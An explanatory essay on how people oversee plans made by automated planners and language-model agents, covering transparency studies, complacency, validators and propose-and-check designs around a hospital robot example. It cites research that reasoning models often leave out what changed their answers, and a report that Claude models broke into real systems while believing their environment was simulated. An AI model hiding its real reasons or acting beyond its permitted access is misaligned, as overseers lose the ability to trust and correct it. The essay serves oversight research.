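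Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had students direct several unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, a program suggested two plans and recommended one. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. On three of the eight missions, the recommended plan was the wrong one because the program hadn't taken something into account, such as the commander's intentions or a new intelligence report.

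Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, gives the results in enough detail to compare the displays:

| Display | What it added | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | Which vehicle should do what | 76% | 55% |
| Reasoning | How speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities counted towards the recommendation | 87% | 67% |
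| Uncertainty | What the program was unsure of, such as how fog would affect speed | 89% | 81% |

These explanations were informative in the sense of the hospital example. When people saw the reasons, they accepted more of the good recommendations and rejected more of the bad ones. Adding information about uncertainty hardly changed how often they accepted good recommendations, but it led them to reject many more of the bad ones. The fuller displays didn't slow participants down or increase their workload.

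The explanations probably worked so well because the operators had information that the program lacked. Once they could see what its recommendation was based on, they could notice what was missing. Nurses can check the planner's reasons in the same way only if they have information it lacks, for example that the north corridor has reopened, because otherwise they have nothing to compare the reasons with.

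If the same rates held in the hospital, the nurse would accept between four and five of the ten faulty plans with the basic display, about three if the display added reasons, and two if it added uncertainty as well. But people have good cause to look closely at a program that is wrong on three missions out of eight. They may look less closely at a robot that is wrong once in ten errands, let alone once in 500.

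Researchers make their programs so unreliable because their studies need many faulty plans. To show with reasonable confidence that a new display cuts the acceptance of faulty plans from 40 to 20 per cent, they need about 80 faulty plans with each display. If only one plan in ten were faulty, they would need about 1,600 plans across the two displays.

### Replications

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a display modified to separate predictions from uncertainty. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, people again performed best with the most information and reported no extra workload, but this time they took significantly longer to respond.

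Several later experiments have used a similar task, in which people choose the better of two vehicles for a mission with the help of advice that is sometimes wrong. Their results differ on the point that matters most to an overseer:

- In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people with a more detailed display accepted good advice more often and were better at telling it from bad advice. They also decided faster and found the work easier.
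- In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, more detail again led to more correct acceptances, faster decisions and lower workload, but people were no better at rejecting bad advice.
- In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, whose first experiment had 73 students complete 150 missions each, more detail made decisions faster but no more accurate. When the researchers combined these results with those of their earlier experiments, accuracy did improve.

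On balance, showing people the reasons for a recommendation seems to help them a little, and more reliably when the recommendation is good than when it is bad. Mercado and colleagues found a large gain in correct rejections, which may be at the upper end of what to expect.

The results on speed also vary. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* plausibly attributes this to its displays using icons and graphics, whereas many others used text, which takes longer to read. This would favour showing the kit robot's overseer a small map with the blocked corridor crossed out, rather than a paragraph about it.

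### When one more fact undid the benefit

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues studied complacency, the tendency to go along with a machine without checking. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while watching for threats and answering messages. A program called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route. It gave one group no reason and another group a short reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third group was given the reason and also told how old the report behind it was, for example one hour.

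People who saw the short reason accepted fewer bad recommendations than people who saw none. The benefit disappeared for those who also saw the age of the report. The researchers think that the age was hard to interpret. For example, fog reported an hour ago may have since lifted or thickened.

Participants who saw no reason, or the short reason with the extra fact, performed worse than those who saw only the short reason, but they reported more trust in RoboLeader. A designer who chose the display that people trusted most would have chosen one with which they performed worse.

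In a second experiment, all the participants could see details of both routes. RoboLeader's reasons then helped little, and they seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as inclined to rely on automation. So it may be a mistake to give everyone the same amount of explanation.

This is a problem for showing the nurse when somebody last confirmed that the kit was in the storeroom, because people couldn't use the age of a report. If the display reads "Last confirmed at 09:10", the nurse still has to work out whether that is recent enough. It might be better to display "Not confirmed since the night shift restocked. Check before sending?", so that the nurse knows what the age means and what to do about it.

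### Reasons can make bad advice more convincing

The persuasive explanations in the hospital example have a real counterpart. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and answer law-school admission test questions, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but explaining it didn't improve them further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

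None of those tasks involved a plan, so the result may not carry over. But there is reason to expect trouble with causal chains in particular, because a chain reads the same whether or not the kit is on the shelf. A nurse who judges the plan by how sensible the chain sounds will accept it in both cases. The chain can help the nurse catch a faulty plan only by prompting the nurse to check an assumption or to recall that it is false.

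Contrastive answers and statements about uncertainty have a better chance of helping overseers, because both can differ between a sound plan and a faulty one. For example, a contrastive answer exposed the planner's mistake about the fire door.

People may also treat an explanation as a substitute for checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants again assigned vehicles to missions, and they could give up some money to verify the advice with a calculator. When the display contained more information, they used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. They also stopped taking extra time over higher-stakes decisions.

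Checking less isn't necessarily bad. They were just as accurate, and a busy nurse would be glad of the same result. But it becomes dangerous when the displayed information is itself wrong, as with an out-of-date stock list, because only an independent check will reveal the mistake.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

An older objection applies however good the explanation is. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers couldn't automate. One of these tasks is monitoring the machine, which people do badly. Even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

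Bainbridge also noted that operators have to take over when something unusual has happened, using skills they have had little chance to practise. And if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors than a person can, a person can't check in real time that the decision is right, and can at best judge whether it looks acceptable.

Execution monitoring answers part of this objection, because a program doesn't get bored and the nurse needn't stare at a map of the corridor. But the nurse still has to catch the problems that the program can't detect, and may not be looking for them if the robot has run smoothly for six months.

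Time pressure makes this worse. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about unmanned vehicles, and people caught fewer of the mistakes when they had 12 seconds. A nurse with a patient waiting may spend less than 12 seconds checking the robot's plan.

The experiments with a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers come closer to the nurse's situation, because the participants had to watch for threats while they kept track of the robot on a display. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, they were best at understanding the robot's reasons and predicting what it would do next when the display showed its predictions as well as its reasons. Adding the robot's uncertainty made no further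 difference, and none of this information increased the participants' workload.

However, the researchers measured awareness there, and nobody had to stop the robot. In most of the other experiments, people decided whether to accept a recommendation when the program presented it. Noticing unprompted that a plan under way has gone wrong, and stopping it in time, is a different task. A good experiment would start the robot on a sound plan, change a fact that only the participant could discover, and measure how long the participant took to act.

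### Getting people to check

If people skip checks that take effort, designers can make checking easier. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), which reports five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find the way out of a maze with the help of a simulated AI system that sometimes gave wrong advice. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice easy to verify. They helped much less when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to work through. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it.

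On this view, a better-worded causal chain won't help the nurse much in overseeing the kit robot, because the plan has four steps and the nurse can already follow it. It is harder to find out whether the kit is really on the shelf. A live picture of the shelf beside the "approve" button would let the nurse check this at a glance.

Designers can also ask people to think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways to do this with 199 people, such as making them decide for themselves first or wait for the advice to appear. People accepted wrong advice less often than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most.

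Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues compared displays that recommended a vehicle with displays that gave only information about the options, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Without a recommendation, people seemed to examine the information more carefully, but they decided more slowly and less accurately. Extra information improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation. So it seems better to delay the planner's proposal than to leave it out.

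A system could also let people call up an explanation when they want one, which would at least have spared the users of the home-cinema assistant unwanted explanations. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants who could choose the more detailed display did so on 41 per cent of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when more was at stake, and having the choice didn't make their decisions more accurate. Similarly, a nurse might not ask about the isolation room, because the plan is simple even though the danger is serious. The system should explain that step without waiting to be asked.

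For such a step, the robot could ask the nurse "Is anyone in the isolation room?" before it displays its plan. The nurse would have to answer from their own knowledge or go and look, instead of simply approving the plan. If the robot asked this forty times a day, the nurse would soon answer automatically, so the hospital would have to reserve the question for steps that nobody can undo.

The hospital could also occasionally insert a plan it knows is faulty, and cancel it if the nurse approves it. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. These test plans give nurses a reason to keep looking, and let the hospital measure how many faulty plans they reject without waiting for real ones.

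## Can plans written by language models be explained and checked in the same way?

A hospital can slip a faulty plan into the nurse's queue only if it knows that the plan is faulty. The kit robot's table of actions makes this easy to check, but many autonomous agents now plan without such a table. They use a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it receives. A nurse could type "Bring the medical kit to the ward" and get back four sentences describing the same four steps as before.

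How far the nurse can rely on those sentences depends on what surrounds the language model:

| Who does what | Record | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The language model writes the plan as text | The steps, plus any reasons that the language model adds | None |
| The language model writes the domain model and the goal, and a classical planner finds the plan | A full plan record | The plan is valid according to the domain model that the language model wrote |
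| The language model proposes plans, and a validator checks them against a domain model | A full plan record, which a program can rebuild from the accepted plan | Every accepted plan is valid according to the domain model |

A program can rebuild the record of any valid plan, so the nurse can get the same explanations for a language model's plan as for a planner's. This requires a domain model, which the plan's text alone doesn't supply.

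### How often the plans are valid

In 2024 the usual view was that language models couldn't plan by themselves but could help with planning as part of a larger system, as *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) argued. Even OpenAI's o1, an early language model trained to reason at length, was "still fallible and without guarantees", according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

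Language models have improved enormously since then. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave them 360 new problems from eight competition domains, including towers of up to 477 blocks. Each language model received the domain model and the problem in PDDL and had to write the plan without any tools. The validator VAL checked every answer. The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner. The results, updated in 2026, were:

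| | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The best language model now solves more of these problems than the best classical planner, although the language models used far more computing power. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem on a single processor core.

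Other tests from 2026 give very different rates. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues describe tasks in ordinary language. In the latest version, GPT-5.4 solved between 7 and 49 per cent of the problems in four planning domains, while Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 per cent. These figures are rough because another language model judged the answers, and its verdicts on the same answers could vary enough to shift a success rate by up to 12 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8 per cent on the planning tasks in *MindTopo* (2026), which are topological puzzles rather than standard planning domains.

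Household errands are more like the kit robot's work. In *GAVEL* (2026), Wang, Hsu and colleagues gave a simulated robot 100 instructions that each combined several chores. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working plans for 24.6 per cent of them, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 38.6 per cent. Both models took less than 20 seconds on each instruction, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used more than 60,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning on one of Corrêa and colleagues' problems. This difference may account for some of the gap between the two studies' results.

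Even at a success rate of 97 per cent, three plans in a hundred fail, and they may read just as well as the others. But a program can easily find many of the failures. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested older language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Of the plans that failed, 89 per cent contained a step whose preconditions didn't hold when the plan reached it.

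### Why written reasoning isn't a plan record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. For the kit errand, this text might include "The robot is now holding the kit, so it can put it down." A plan record would also contain the fact that the robot is holding the kit, but that fact would come from the action table, and a program could trace it to the step that made it true. A language model can write the sentence even if no step in the plan picks up the kit.

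A language model's reasoning is more like a search trace and can be informative in the same way. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that the model often recognised a familiar puzzle even though every name in it was scrambled.

Unlike an ordinary search trace, a language model's reasoning may omit what determined the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) demonstrated this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and examining the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old and the questions didn't involve planning, so the percentages may differ for a current agent. Reasoning that leaves out the hint can still look complete to an overseer.

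Suppose the robot writes in its reasoning that it will go through the lobby because the corridor is full of beds. The nurse can look into the corridor to check whether it is full, which is useful whether or not the beds were the real cause of the robot's choice.

### When the language model writes the domain model

A language model can also translate the task into PDDL and leave the planning to a classical planner. La Malfa and colleagues found that this raised GPT-5.4's success rate in the four planning domains to between 90 and 100 per cent. It made almost no difference to the success rate of Gemini 3 Flash, which was already solving nearly every task. However, the planner's plans came with a record and a guarantee.

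The errors move from the plan to the translation. Suppose the language model writes the kit robot's action table and forgets that moving deletes the robot's old position. The planner will then find a plan with only three steps:

1. move(ward, storeroom). The robot is in the storeroom and, according to the table, still in the ward.
2. pickUp(kit, storeroom). The robot is holding the kit.
3. putDown(kit, ward). The kit is in the ward.

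A validator that uses the same table will accept this plan. The causal links also look correct, because "robot in ward" holds at the start and no step in the table deletes it. But the real robot will still be in the storeroom when it has to put the kit down in the ward.

This mistake makes the problem easier to solve, so it's risky to judge a translation by whether a planner can find a plan. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026), by Liu, Kong and colleagues, uses this as its main measure. They had two small language models write domain models for ten competition domains from short descriptions. At the first attempt, the planner found plans for 53 per cent of the test problems with DeepSeek-v4-flash's domain models and 71 per cent with GPT-5-mini's. They then added a system that checks each action and returns the planner's error messages to the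 language model, which raised the rates to 95 and 93 per cent.

They also compared the generated domain models with the correct ones and found that, on average, the generated models contained 98 or 99 per cent of the correct preconditions and 97 per cent of the correct effects. That is impressive, but at this rate a domain model with a hundred effects would lack three, and one missing effect is enough to cause the problem in the three-step plan above. The comparison also ignored any wrong preconditions and effects that the language models had added.

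The refinement stops as soon as a planner finds a plan for one sample problem. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a planner's diagnostics to repair translations. This feedback helps when a domain model is too strict, but once the planner finds a plan, its output doesn't show whether the domain model is too permissive.

*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes a stronger test, which runs known valid plans through the new domain model. If a step is impossible, one of its preconditions may be wrong, or an earlier step may lack an effect. If the plan ends without reaching the goal, an effect is probably wrong or missing. But the correct four-step kit plan would pass this test even with the faulty table, because every precondition still holds and the kit still ends up in the ward.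 A hospital would also have to test plans that should fail, such as the three-step plan.

It would be safer for an expert to write and test the domain model once, and for the language model to translate only the goals. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, recommend this approach for testing video games, where one domain model can serve hundreds of tests. They gave six language models from 2025 90 goals that employees of their company had written in ordinary language. The domain models could express only half of these goals, and the correct response to each of the others was to explain that the goal couldn't be expressed. The language models responded correctly to 92 to 96 per cent of the goals. Each wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 requests that had no correct translation.

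Older results were much worse. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests on a 2024 benchmark in which more than 96 per cent of PDDL translations were grammatical but only 25 to 34 per cent had the right meaning. Those tests are not directly comparable with Balyo and colleagues' goals, but they show that correct grammar is weak evidence of correct meaning.

A request that the domain model can't express is dangerous because the system can appear to succeed without doing what was asked. If the nurse asks for the kit at bed 12 and the domain model has no facts about beds, the language model may write `at(kit, ward)`. The planner will then find a valid plan for the wrong goal. The nurse could catch this if the robot first displayed the translated goal in plain words: "The kit will be somewhere in the ward."

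Sometimes a request has two readings. La Malfa and colleagues found that a trip-planning benchmark counted a day of travel towards the stay in both cities, whereas GPT-5 counted it only towards the city the traveller was leaving. A planner can produce a flawless itinerary under either reading, so only the traveller can say which is right.

### Proposing and checking

In a propose-and-check system, the language model suggests a plan and a separate program tests it. According to *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), such a system is sound if its checkers are sound, but its completeness depends on whether the language model ever suggests a plan that works.

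Suppose that the language model forgets to pick up the kit and proposes three steps. The validator simulates them in order:

| Step | Precondition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. move(ward, storeroom) | robot in ward | holds |
| 2. move(storeroom, ward) | robot in storeroom | holds |
| 3. putDown(kit, ward) | robot in ward | holds |
| 3. putDown(kit, ward) | robot holding kit | **unsupported** |

The starting state doesn't contain "robot holding kit", and neither of the first two steps adds it. The validator therefore rejects the plan and returns the failing step and the missing fact. The language model might then insert pickUp(kit, ward) just before the last step. The validator would reject this too, because the kit isn't in the ward. If the model then puts pickUp(kit, storeroom) between the two trips instead, the validator will accept the plan.

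The information in the feedback affects how often this works. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), Ray and Goyal had two small language models plan their way through 50 text adventure games, with up to four attempts at each. With only a general error message, the models won 14 and 8 games. When the message gave the location of the failure and the rejected command, they won 18 and 9. When it also listed commands that were possible at that point, they won 36 and 29. The same information written as ordinary prose worked almost as well.

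For the kit plan, a list of the actions possible at the failing step could mislead a language model. The robot is then back in the ward with an empty gripper, so it can either go to the storeroom or pick up the chair. A model choosing from this list might send the robot to the storeroom a second time, which would give a six-step plan that starts with a pointless round trip. Goal regression gives a better hint because it shows that "robot holding kit" must be true before the last step, and only picking up the kit can make it true. The robot can do that only in the storeroom, where it already is after the first step.

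Wang and colleagues' system makes such repairs itself when the action rules determine them. For example, if a plan has the robot grasp something out of reach, the system adds a step to move within reach. It returns a plan to the language model only when the rules don't determine a repair. On the 100 household instructions, this raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol from 24.6 to 99.2 per cent, and that of Claude Sonnet 5 from 38.6 to 99.4 per cent. The rate for Qwen3-4B, a language model small enough to run locally, rose from 2.4 to 75.2 per cent, well above the larger models' rates without checking.

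The system also requires the robot to close any container it has opened and to switch off dangerous appliances, which rules out some harmful side effects. The tests didn't include the physical difficulties of moving and grasping, so a real robot would probably do worse.

As with translation, many of the remaining errors arose before planning. When Wang and colleagues tried a larger set of 500 instructions with another small language model, 38 failed. In 21 of these, the system had misidentified the objects in the instruction, and only 5 failed because the robot couldn't carry out the plan.

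The checker has to be a real validator rather than another call to the language model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used a second call to the same model to review each action before the agent took it. Impossible actions ended 66 per cent of the solvable tasks with this critic and 67 per cent without it. The critic also used up so many attempts that 15 per cent of the tasks ran out of time, compared with less than 1 per cent without it.

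A series of rejected proposals does not prove that a task is impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' language models recognised impossible tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts. A system therefore needs a rule for when to give up. In the *Prefix Executability* (2026) experiments, the agent goes ahead without an accepted plan if the checker has rejected five plans. This is reasonable in a simulation, where the researchers want to score every attempt, but a hospital robot should stop and ask the nurse.

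A validator does not check whether the starting facts are true. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests while acting on the false premise that their environment was simulated.

### Learning to work backward

Some researchers have tried to have a neural network learn goal regression itself. In *Regression Planning Networks* (2019), Xu, Martín-Martín and colleagues trained a network on demonstrations of tasks, without giving it an action table. It works from features of the objects in view, such as patches of a camera image:

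1. It predicts which parts of the goal are already true.
2. It predicts which of the other parts has to come first.
3. It predicts whether the robot's controller can achieve that part directly. If so, the robot does it.
4. If not, the network predicts what must be true beforehand, and starts again with that as the goal.

If the goal is to hold an apple that is in a closed fridge, for example, the network should predict that the fridge must be open first. After training on two-dish meals, it planned three-dish meals with more ingredients almost optimally in a simulated kitchen.

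The intermediate goals are symbolic, so an overseer can read them much like regressed conditions. But the network only predicts what is needed, without the regression formula's guarantee. If it overlooks a locked storeroom, the list of intermediate goals will be shorter, and a monitor that relies on the list won't check the lock.

More recent systems tend to compute the backward step and use learning elsewhere. Chen and colleagues' planner MOOSE, for example, uses the exact formula for this step. Wang and colleagues use a language model for the overall plan and a neural network to guess where objects are. Their program then uses written rules to work back from a failed precondition to the action that would satisfy it.

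### People who review the plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He and colleagues studied how people work with agents of this kind. In a simulation, 248 participants used a language model as an assistant for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people were involved in carrying it out. But people readily trusted wrong plans that looked plausible.

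A nurse's approval of a well-written plan is weak evidence that the plan works, so a validator should reject impossible plans before the nurse sees them.

NASA used more thorough checks for the routes Claude planned for its Mars rover Perseverance, which drove them on 8 and 10 December 2025. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, Claude worked from the same images and data as human planners. It identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples in orbital images and laid out a path with waypoints, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. The drives covered about 400 metres in total, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

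Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory checked the plan before sending it. NASA reports that they ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Particle.news' *Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Mars Drives Using Claude* adds that they reviewed the commands and adjusted them slightly. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody could have steered the rover around a mistake during the drive.

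This was also a propose-and-check system, with a detailed simulation and a team of engineers in place of a validator. The simulation tested much more than a list of preconditions, and it required no explanation of why Claude had chosen the route. It still depended on a description of the rover and the ground, just as a validator depends on its domain model. A ward nurse has no such simulation or team of engineers, so a program would have to do most of the checking before the nurse saw the kit plan.
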